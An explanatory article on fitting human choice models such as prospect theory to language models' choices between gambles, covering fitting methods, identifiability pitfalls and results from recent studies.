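# Do cognitive models built for humans predict the choices of language models?

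## What would it mean for a model of human choice to transfer?

A cognitive model of choice describes mathematically, with a few adjustable parameters, how a person turns information into a choice. Psychologists and economists built these models for people and have tested them for decades. In the 2020s, researchers also began fitting them to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because these systems now make or advise on decisions involving money and risk.

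Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 360 people in the United States and 20 language models to choose between an 80% chance of winning $5,000, with nothing otherwise, and a sure $3,500. They also posed two similar choices. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average takes it. People often prefer the sure money when the gamble is a likely gain. When the sums are losses, they tend to switch, accepting an 80% chance of losing $5,000 to avoid a certain loss of $3,500. A model of human choice transfers to the extent that the same equation predicts the answers of both people and language models. But "predict" can mean several things here, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing these meanings.

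### Models of a limited chooser

An expected-value maximiser always takes the option with the highest average payoff. Most of the studies use it as their rational benchmark (Ge and colleagues call it *economicus*), but other agents can be rational too. Someone with no use for more than $3,500 can take option B without making a mistake, and Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that lottery choices alone do not distinguish that reason from a dislike of risk. The benchmark is useful because it has no adjustable parameters, so its prediction for every gamble, except exact ties, is fixed before anyone collects data.

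Economists traditionally assumed that people maximise expected utility, which is the same calculation with subjective worth in place of money. Herbert Simon objected in papers published in 1955 and 1956. He proposed bounded rationality, the idea that we can only judge whether a decision is rational relative to the environment and the decision-maker's limited mental resources (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020, *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations*). A shopper who buys the first decent kettle may be choosing well, given the hours a full comparison would take.

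Prospect theory describes how people systematically depart from the benchmark. In the version presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than total wealth. An extra $100 matters less the further it lies from that point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. A step from 90% to certainty moves them more than a step from 60% to 70%, which partly explains the appeal of the sure $3,500. Fits to language models commonly use four parameters: value curvature (σ), loss aversion (λ), probability weighting (γ) and choice sensitivity (β), which measures how reliably the higher-valued option is chosen. A value of 1 for σ, λ or γ means no distortion, and a β of 0 means random choice. The theory predicts which option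 people pick and how often, but it does not include time.

Drift diffusion models also predict how long a choice takes. They assume that evidence for the two options arrives in noisy pieces and that the decision-maker keeps a running total of the difference. The decision-maker chooses an option when the total reaches the boundary on that option's side. If one option is clearly better, the total reaches a boundary quickly, and nearly always the same one. If the sure $3,500 and the gamble feel about equally good, the model predicts a slow answer that may change if the choice is repeated. Someone who requires more evidence before choosing is both slower and more accurate. The same few parameters therefore have to account for both choices and response times, which is a harder test than accounting for choices alone.

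Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, predicts how much effort a person will put into a problem. The researcher works out the ideal solution, specifies how much the mind can compute, and looks for the best strategy within that limit, weighing the time and effort of thinking against its benefit. Wesslen and colleagues recount the example of anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they think of. If every adjustment away from that number takes time, people should adjust least when the penalty for taking time is high and the penalty for errors is low. In an online experiment on estimating when a bus would arrive, the size of the bias did vary with those two penalties.

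### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and nothing else, the choice is the next token.

Suppose the network gives A 70% and B 30%. A setting called the sampling temperature governs how the software picks between them. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token, so it picks A practically every time. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so A comes up about 70 times in 100. At 0.7 the odds shift slightly toward A, which comes up about 77 times in 100.

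Studies differ in the sampling temperature they use. Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1, while Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, mostly asked once at temperature 0. A fitted β therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose, and people have no equivalent setting. At temperature 0, a model that favors an option 70 to 30 gives the same answer as one that favors it 99 to 1. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using the scores from which token probabilities are computed, but those scores were unavailable for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

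The context window is the text that a language model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the question and any earlier answers left in. An experimenter can give a model the same gamble fifty times with no record of its earlier answers, which nobody can do with a person. Leaving those answers in can change the result. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 how winning or losing up to £12 would feel. When the prompt included the model's previous ratings, its new ratings were on average closer to proportional to the amount of money.

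A language model may also write out its reasoning before it answers, and every token it writes becomes part of the context. If the reasoning contains the line "0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000", the probabilities for the final answer depend on that line, and option A becomes much more likely. Researchers often treat these reasoning tokens as a counterpart of thinking time. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests from 2024 in which choices between gambles were almost completely rational with written reasoning, but without it were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

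How much a model writes depends largely on its training. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it may continue the gamble above with an option C or an answer key. Post-training with examples, preferences or rewards teaches the model to answer the question. Developers tune conversational models for dialogue, and these normally answer without a long working-out. Reasoning models have learned to write the working-out before they answer.

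Ge and colleagues found that conversational and reasoning models formed two separate groups in how they chose. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of the expected-value maximiser. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. None of the seven models chose much like the human participants. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

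The distinction between the two kinds has since become less clear, because users can no longer switch reasoning off in several frontier models. Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer systems and found that GPT-5.6 matched the expected-value benchmark almost exactly, while Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse.

### Four grades of transfer

A claim that a human model "works" for a language model can mean any of four things:

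1. Form: the equation fits the language model's choices when its parameters are free to take any value.
2. Parameters: the equation fits with the values that describe people.
3. Prediction: a fit made in one set of situations predicts choices in new ones.
4. Process: the steps in the cognitive model describe what happens inside the language model on the way to its choice.

The form of a cognitive model, meaning its equation, is the easiest part to transfer. Marks and Vollberg had nine post-trained language models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles, and a version of prospect theory fitted best for eight of them. This is weak evidence that they choose as people do, because the equation can fit an expected-value maximiser just as well as a loss-averse person. Maximising expected value is the special case of prospect theory in which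 σ, λ and γ are all 1 and β is very high. Even so, the form sometimes fails to transfer: when Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory to seven language models in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, two of them (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) missed both of the study's thresholds for a usable fit.

A model of human choice can have the right form for a language model but need different parameter values. In Marks and Vollberg's data, the loss-aversion parameter λ was between 0.88 and 1.59, against a standard human estimate of about 2.25. This difference can change decisions. Other things being equal, a chooser with a λ of 2.25 would refuse a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £6, while one with a λ of 1.1 would accept it. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whose preferences did not resemble the predictions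 of prospect theory with the curvature set at 0.88, the usual human figure. Because that comparison used fixed values, it is stronger evidence against the human parameters than against the form of the theory.

Even when fitted parameters agree, the match can be weak evidence that people and a language model choose alike. In one fit by Ge and colleagues, σ was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, and γ was 0.79 for people and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. Yet GPT-5.1 chose almost like an expected-value maximiser and the people did not, a difference that appeared entirely in the choice sensitivity parameter. The agreement is also fragile. The 95% interval for the human σ ran from 0.32 to 3.59, and the estimate dropped to 0.04 when Ge and colleagues used the more usual form of prospect theory, with a separate λ.

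Even when a language model's fitted parameters look human, they may not predict its choices. DeepSeek-Chat also had a σ and γ near the human estimates when Ge and colleagues stated the gambles as odds. When they then showed it the same gambles as lists of past payoffs, its choice sensitivity for losses fell from 149 to 0.01, meaning it went from nearly always picking the better-valued option to choosing at random. A forecast based on the stated odds would have been badly wrong about the lists. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) raises the broader concern that researchers often tailor cognitive models to one domain, and that these models do not easily extend to open-ended language.

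Prediction can succeed without human parameters, though. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 treated very different scenarios as purely numerical bets, so simple expected-value calculations largely predict its choices across them. Their gambles all had even odds, and they have not yet tested whether lottery choices predict riskier conduct by an AI agent, such as breaking a rule for a large payoff.

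The most demanding claim is that a model of human choice also describes the process a language model uses to choose. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the machinery that runs the procedure, and Ku and colleagues apply the same division to language models. Many procedures can give the same answers, so matching choices are weak evidence that the procedures match. The St. Petersburg game is a good test. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The average payoff is infinite, yet people offer only a small sum to play.

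Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, put the game to 28 language models at temperature 0.7. All but two made finite bids, with a median of $10, which looks very human. They then capped the game at 20 tosses, which lowers the average payoff to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models tracked the exact average, whereas a person might well bid less because the giant prizes are gone.

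Outside gambling, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in *CogBattery*. Models could reproduce the direction of a human effect while making different errors.

A process can also match only in part. Sun and colleagues tested a theory that shoppers first use the setting to class a purchase as a treat or a necessity, and that this class then shifts their attention between quality and price. Across 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, cues that suggested a treat more than doubled the average rate of choosing the premium product. Other patterns in the choices were consistent with the classing step. The shift in attention was mostly absent. Among the ten models where the researchers could measure it, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both less sensitivity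 to price and more sensitivity to quality. Since all of this evidence comes from behaviour, a stronger test would alter activity inside the network and check whether the choice changes as the theory predicts.

### Why anyone would want a specification

A behavioural specification states what a system does or should do, precisely enough that somebody can check the system's behaviour against it. "Refuses any even bet unless the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss" is one, but "careful with money" is too vague to check.

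Such statements have a practical use. The trading platform Robinhood, as Marks and Vollberg note, lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated brokerage accounts. An agent that maximises expected returns will accept bets that a customer with ordinary loss aversion would turn down, and the customer would want to know this before the trade. A fitted cognitive model is attractive because it would summarise the relevant behaviour of a network with billions of connections in about four readable numbers. For this purpose, the model must predict choices in situations outside the data used to fit it, but its numbers need not match those fitted to humans.

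## How is a human choice model fitted to a language model?

A researcher fits a choice model by recording many choices and searching for the parameter values that make the model's equation best reproduce them. The steps are the same for people and language models, but the data can differ because some language models almost never vary their choices.

### From gambles to parameters

Researchers first choose the gambles, because these determine which parameters they can estimate from the answers. Wang and colleagues took 35 pairs of gambles from a 2010 economics experiment. In one series, option K has a 30% chance of paying $40 and otherwise pays $10. Option U has a 90% chance of paying $5 and otherwise pays a larger prize, which rises from $68 in the first pair to $1,700 in the last. K is worth $19 on average, so an expected-value maximiser switches to U at the seventh pair, where the prize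 reaches $150. Someone who dislikes risk switches later, while someone who exaggerates small probabilities switches earlier. One series cannot separate these two tendencies, so a second one uses different odds.

The researcher then puts each question to the language model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues asked each question 256 times at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which gave 8,960 answers per model. If a model picks K in 192 of the 256 answers for a pair, its choice rate for K in that pair is 75%.

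Prospect theory assigns a value U to each option, but it needs a further rule to turn values into probabilities. Most studies assume a logistic rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

Suppose A is worth 2 units more than B to the chooser. The rule gives A a probability of 50% if β is 0, about 73% if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% if β is 5.

The size of β depends on the units. When σ is 1, counting money in cents instead of dollars makes every difference in value 100 times larger, so β must be 100 times smaller to give the same predictions. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, therefore sets the worst outcome in a study at 0 and the best at 1, and warns against comparing sensitivities between studies with different outcomes. Wang and colleagues left β out of their rule, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. The fitted values of the other parameters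 then also reflect any noise in the choices. When Ge and colleagues fixed β at 1, the fitted σ for GPT-5.1 was 338, compared with 1.33 when β could vary.

Researchers usually choose the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Say a language model takes a gamble three times out of four. A setting that predicts 75% gives those answers a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.11, while a setting that predicts 50% gives them only 0.06. The likelihood is the product of such probabilities over all the answers, and a computer searches for the parameters that maximise it. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared gap between predicted and observed choice rates. This criterion is less sensitive to answers that a setting treats as nearly impossible. If a setting predicts an answer once in a million times and the language model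 gives it once in a hundred, the likelihood falls sharply but the squared gap barely changes.

Either search can stop at parameter values that fit better than nearby ones but are not the best overall, so Ge and colleagues ran theirs from 20 starting points. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each parameter value is given the language model's answers and so also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

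The last step is held-out prediction. An equation with four free parameters can fit noise in the data, so the researcher tests it on choices not used in the fit. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) repeated the fit for each agent on three different splits of the data, with five starting points for each split.

### What the measures of fit miss

Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and observed choice rates. If an equation predicts 60% and 80% where the observed rates are 70% and 75%, the gaps are 10 and 5 points and the error is 0.075. But a low error can be uninformative. If a language model chooses close to 50:50 in every gamble, an equation that always predicts 50% has almost no error, even though it doesn't describe how the model responds to money or odds.

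McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how much a fitted equation improves on a baseline that ignores the gambles. It is 1 minus the ratio of the equation's log-likelihood to the baseline's. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the equation gave every recorded choice a probability of 100%. Randomness in the chooser's decisions lowers the score, as do the equation's own errors. If a chooser takes option A 75% of the time in every gamble, an equation that predicts exactly that probability scores only 0.19 against a 50:50 baseline.

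The score also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues used a 50:50 guess, while Marks and Vollberg used the overall rate at which each model gambled, which is harder to beat. For Llama 4 Maverick, every equation based on money predicted choices worse than that constant rate, with scores between −0.13 and −0.24.

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the observed rates across gambles. Constant errors don't affect it, so predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with observed rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. Correlation can also rank fits differently from an error measure. In one of Ge and colleagues' fits, the correlation was higher for Gemini-2.5-Flash than for people (0.87 against 0.79), but so was the mean squared error (0.015 against 0.004).

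A fit can score well on two measures without producing meaningful parameters. Wang and colleagues counted a fit as usable if the mean absolute error was at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. The fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed, with an error of 0.047 and a pseudo-R² of 0.116. But its fitted λ was 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed, which would mean that losses hardly affect the model's choices.

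### Why pure losses cannot separate λ from β

Prospect theory values a loss of x at −λ times x to the power σ. If every outcome in both options is a loss, λ multiplies every term. Each option is then worth −λ × T, where T is its total before λ comes in. The logistic rule multiplies the difference between the options by β:

β × [U(A) − U(B)] = β × [−λT(A) + λT(B)] = βλ × [T(B) − T(A)]

Only the product βλ affects the prediction. For example, in a choice between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500, with amounts and odds undistorted, the expected losses in thousands of dollars are 4 and 3.5. The rule gives the gamble a probability of 38% both when β = 0.5 and λ = 2 and when β = 1 and λ = 1. These two settings cannot be distinguished however many more answers are collected. This problem is called a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine the value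 of either parameter.

λ does not affect choices between gambles with only gains, so those choices can be used to estimate β. A researcher who assumes that the same β applies to losses can then divide it out of the product to get λ. Marks and Vollberg point out that this λ would measure how consistently the chooser acts on losses compared with gains. Loss aversion ordinarily concerns mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss. In a 50:50 mixed gamble with σ at 1, the chooser is indifferent about taking the bet when the gain is λ times the loss, whatever β is. Mixed gambles can therefore separate the two parameters, but only seven of the 35 pairs that Wang and colleagues used were mixed.

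Ge and colleagues used no mixed gambles. They fitted both the standard equation and a version that drops λ and has separate β values for gains and losses. These are two parameterisations, meaning that they divide the same behaviour among adjustable numbers in different ways. The table shows their results for gambles with stated odds.

| Chooser | σ, standard equation | λ, standard equation | σ, separate β values | Mean squared error, standard / separate |
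|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 | 66 | 0.87 | 0.004 / 0.004 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.002 / 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.012 / 0.007 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.019 / 0.014 |

For people, the two values of σ give the same error but describe very different choosers. With σ at 0.04, a prize 100 times larger is worth only 1.2 times as much to the chooser, and with σ at 0.87 it is worth about 55 times as much. Ge and colleagues think σ and γ probably had to compensate for the confusion of λ with β in the standard fit. The λ column is no more trustworthy, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both chose much like expected-value maximisers, yet one λ is over 1,700 times the other.

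A better design can make a parameter identifiable but still leave its estimate imprecise. Helzner studied choices in which the chooser has to judge the odds itself, so different combinations of beliefs about the odds and values for the outcomes can explain the same choices. Adding gambles with stated odds makes the values identifiable in principle, but in simulations with the same total number of choices, it narrowed the intervals around their estimates by less than 1%.

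### The agent that always takes the better bet

If a chooser takes the better option in every recorded gamble, raising β always raises the likelihood, because it moves the predictions closer to 100%. No finite value of β is best. Statisticians call this complete separation, and a fit to such data needs either a prior assumption about β or a limit on the search to return a finite estimate. Ge and colleagues capped every parameter at 1,000, and GPT-5.1's fitted β for gains was exactly 1,000, which means only that β was too high to measure.

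The other parameters become uncertain as well, since any setting that ranks the options correctly predicts the same choices. Many settings do so for the three base pairs in Ge and colleagues' experiment. If the chooser does not distort probabilities, every σ from about 0.73 to 1.24 puts the option with the higher average first in all three. If γ can vary too, σ can range more widely. A σ of 0.87 with a γ of 0.81 gives the same three rankings as a σ of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16, although a σ below 1 normally indicates caution about gains and a σ above 1 a taste for risk. Both pairs of values are estimates for GPT-5.1, one from each parameterisation.

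Confidence intervals may hide this problem. Ge and colleagues computed theirs by simulating new choices from the fitted equation and refitting it 1,000 times. If the equation makes every choice nearly certain, the simulated data are almost the same each time, so the interval for DeepSeek-R1's β for losses ran from 711 to 711. For GPT-5.1, the 95% interval for σ was 1.28 to 1.35, which does not contain the estimate of 0.87 from the same parameterisation.

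Several theories can also fit such an agent at once, and which fits best may depend on one kind of choice. In a stock-trading task by Marks and Vollberg, GPT-5-nano bought whenever the average return was positive and declined whenever it was negative. In 184 of the 1,350 offers, the possible gain equalled the possible loss, and the model declined them all. Prospect theory fitted far better than expected value, with a λ of 1.106 and an interval of 1.101 to 1.115. But nearly all of the improvement came from those 184 offers, where the expected-value equation has to predict a 50% chance of buying. Any λ slightly above 1 would reproduce the refusals, and so would the rule "if the average is zero, don't buy". Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret λ when the fitted equation predicts 98% or more of the choices, which was the case for five of the six combinations of model and condition in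 that task.

Better-chosen gambles would help more than extra repetitions. A researcher trying to find out whether an agent's σ is 0.87 or 1 needs pairs of gambles whose ranking differs between those two values.

### Traps in collecting the answers

When the answer is the next token, halving the sampling temperature doubles the fitted sensitivity, β, because the software divides the token scores by the temperature before sampling. If the model reasons in writing first, the relation is less simple because temperature affects every token of the reasoning. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for all their models, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano accept only 1.0, so differences in β between models may partly reflect the setting. Helzner varied the temperature for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks each. The fitted β changed in a clear pattern in two of the four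 combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 "participants" per model by running each model 30 times with different selections of gambles. They state that the resulting intervals describe one model under their prompts and settings, not a population of people or models. Repetition has the same limit in Wang and colleagues' data, where 8,960 answers give narrow intervals but cover only 35 pairs.

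Pooling people's answers creates a different problem. If 70% of participants choose A, each person may be certain but disagree with the others, whereas if one language model chooses A in 70% of its runs, the variation is within that model. Ge and colleagues fitted a single equation to the pooled answers of all their human participants, so a low human β in that study may reflect disagreement between people more than noise in each person's choices.

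Some language models have a position bias, meaning they tend to choose whichever option comes first. If the gamble is always option B, this bias looks like risk aversion. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes that error, but a model that always answers "A" will then appear to choose at random, because it selects each option 50% of the time. Researchers therefore have to inspect the results for each order separately before averaging them.

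**Invalid answers.** Ge and colleagues computed choice rates only from answers that contained a valid choice. This is harmless if failures are random, but if a model refuses mainly when the losses are large, the remaining answers misrepresent its choices. Software can also misread a valid answer. In a task where models rated their feelings about outcomes, Marks and Vollberg's program recorded the last number in each reply. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and explained it afterwards, so the program recorded the wrong number in 25 of 2,400 trials. In 14 of those, the wrong number was also a possible rating, so the error was found only by checking the stored replies.

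A language model's training data may include the classic experiments, along with the usual answers and the theory that explains them. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000. Ge and colleagues changed the amounts to 5,000 and 3,500 to make recall less likely, but a model could still recognise the type of problem. Wang, Li and Chen generated their lotteries at random, which protects better against recall, while Wang and colleagues reused published amounts.

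### Tests for a convincing fit

A fitted cognitive model should first outperform simple baselines, such as a constant gambling rate and an expected-value rule with β as its only parameter. The comparison has to account for extra parameters, because a more flexible equation nearly always fits the same data better. Marks and Vollberg used the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. When GPT-5-nano was given all its gambles in one list, the expected-value rule scored better than prospect theory on this criterion. For a nearly deterministic agent, the baselines should also include a rule for ties.

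The fitting procedure itself needs a test, called parameter recovery. The researcher simulates choices from an equation with known parameters, fits the equation to those choices, and checks whether the estimates match the known values. If the simulated chooser has a λ of 2 but the fit estimates a λ of 1 and doubles β, the experiment cannot measure loss aversion. In Helzner's simulations, the sensitivity parameter was recovered accurately, but beliefs and values remained poorly determined.

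Model recovery applies the same idea to rival models. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits all of them to each data set, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) reports such a test for models of a human learning task, with simulated data sets matching its 23 participants. The comparison often selected a simpler model even when the fullest model had generated the data, probably because the fullest model contained the simpler models' rules as special cases. Selecting one of those simpler models on real data would therefore be weak evidence against the fullest model.

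Finally, the equation has to predict choices between new gambles, because setting aside some of the 256 answers to each question tests only whether the language model gives the same answers again. Wang, Li and Chen tried many forms of the value function for each language model, then tested their fits on newly generated gambles. The best form predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Guessing would predict about half. Wang, Li and Chen criticise earlier studies for interpreting a language model's fitted parameters without first checking how well the equation predicted its choices.

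## Does prospect theory predict how language models choose between gambles?

Prospect theory fits the choices of many language models, but it often predicts the wrong choice when researchers use the standard parameter values for people. Most recent models accept bets that a person described by those parameters would refuse. It is less clear how much the good fits support the theory, because an agent that only compares average payoffs would make most of the same choices.

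### The equations and one bet

Prospect theory first converts each amount of money x into a subjective value. With value curvature σ and loss aversion λ, the value function is:

v(x) = x^σ if x is a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^σ if x is a loss

The theory then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If a gamble has one possible gain and one possible loss, you multiply the value of each by its weight and add the results. Turning the gamble down leaves the chooser at the reference point, which has a value of 0.

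For people, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated σ at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With a γ of 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 90% chance gets about 71%.

Suppose a coin toss wins $100 or loses $60. With the 1992 parameter values, the gain is worth 57.5 and the loss −82.6. The two 50% chances have weights of about 0.42 and 0.45, so the whole bet is worth about −13 and the theory predicts that a person refuses it. For a chooser with a λ of 1.05 and no other distortion, the bet is worth 50 − 31.5, or +18.5, so the theory predicts that the chooser accepts. The logistic choice rule makes both predictions probabilistic. If β is 0.1, the first chooser has a 21% chance of accepting and the second an 86% chance.

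Most of the difference comes from λ. A chooser with the human σ and γ but a λ of 1.05 values the bet at about +7, and would refuse it only if λ were above about 1.45.

Researchers disagree about whether people's λ is above that point. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) lists three recent analyses of human experiments. One averages 150 studies and gets a λ of 1.96, and another gets 1.31 from 17 studies. The third, which Yechiam co-wrote, reanalyses the first one's data and gets 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no set order. With a λ of 1.31 or 1.07, the theory predicts that people accept the coin toss. Studies of language models often use the 1992 figures as their human benchmark, as *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does, which makes the models look less human than the lower estimates would.

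### Answers to the classic questions

One way to test the theory is to ask language models the questions psychologists originally asked people, and count the human-like answers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 such questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. Six were about preferences, and three of those tested parts of prospect theory. The other ten were about beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

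One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, you have received $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

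Prospect theory predicts this switch because it assumes people value changes from a reference point rather than final wealth. With the 1992 parameters, the sure gain is worth 237 and the gamble 184, while the sure loss is worth −534 and the gamble −446. Bini and colleagues classed the switch as human-like and choosing the sure option in both scenarios as rational. An expected-value maximiser would be indifferent in both scenarios, so we can't tell from this question whether a model compares expected values.

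The four largest current models in the study gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models tended to have more human-like preferences and more accurate beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, while the small Claude 3 Haiku did so for three. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two belief questions, and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly right on five.

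Bini and colleagues found the same split in two tasks with charts, which six of the models could read. When the models decided how much to invest in a stock, the larger ones were more influenced by the visually striking parts of its price history, as people are. When they forecast a random series, the smaller ones behaved as if each value depended more on the last than it did. People often make this error, but the larger models mostly avoided it. Telling a model to think as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational in both groups of questions.

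The question on probability weighting was the main exception. All four large models sometimes answered it in a way that was neither rational nor human-like, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so only on this question.

The human-like answers are weak evidence for prospect theory because the prompts used the psychologists' original questions, which larger models are more likely to have memorised. Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models chose much like expected-value maximisers, so the trend towards human preferences did not continue in every later model.

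### Thirty-five pairs of lotteries

To measure how strong a preference is, researchers have to fit prospect theory's equations to the choices, not just count human-like answers. Wang and colleagues, whose study has also circulated as *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, used lotteries that the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for an experiment in Vietnam.

The first 14 pairs are the series in which one prize rises from $68 to $1,700. In the next 14, option K has a 90% chance of paying $40 and otherwise pays $30. Option U has a 70% chance of paying a prize that ranges from $54 to $130 across the pairs, and otherwise pays $5. An expected-value maximiser takes U in all 14. The last seven pairs are the mixed gambles that provide the information about λ. Both options in each of these pairs are coin tosses.

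Wang and colleagues tested seven models. They switched off reasoning in the five open-weight ones and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in experiments with people. The results therefore describe choices made without a calculation that many current models would normally do.

The open-weight models gave these estimates (a usable fit needs an error of at most 0.20 and a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10):

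| Chooser | σ | λ | γ | Mean absolute error | Pseudo-R² | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Tanaka) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |

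The values of σ are close together and somewhat below the human value. In four of the five models γ is below 1, so they overweight small probabilities, as people do. Wang and colleagues point out that Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, an earlier attempt to measure the same three tendencies.

The estimates of λ show no such pattern. Qwen2.5-14B's λ of 1.909 is the closest to the human value, but it is poor evidence of human-like loss aversion because the model is one of the two that failed both thresholds. Qwen2.5-7B passed, but with a γ of 3.645 it would give a 10% chance almost no weight.

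The lotteries are also badly spaced for measuring λ in language models. A chooser with no other distortion prefers U in the first of the seven coin-toss pairs only if λ is below about 0.3, and in the second only if λ is below about 1.5. Changing λ within that range doesn't change which option the chooser prefers in any of the seven pairs. A λ of 0.6 can therefore be distinguished from a λ of 1.4 only by how often the model picks its preferred options, which also depends on how noisy its choices are. The design works better for people, whose λ in the Vietnamese experiment lay between two later switching points, at about 2.4 and 3.6.

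Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts, and they recommend using models with at least 14 billion parameters. Their numerical results only weakly support this advice, because the 14-billion-parameter model missed both thresholds, while Mistral, with 7 billion, met them.

### When "likely" replaces a number

People seldom know exact odds in daily life, so Wang and colleagues also tested words such as "likely" and "doubtful". They first estimated the probability that each model treated as equivalent to each word. Models chose between option K, which offered a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and option U, which described the chance of winning the same prize with a word. The estimate for each word was the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. For example, if a model chose K 40% of the time when the stated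 chance was 55%, and 60% of the time when it was 65%, the estimate would be 60%.

| Word | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| likely | 80% | 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| possible | 60% | 5% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
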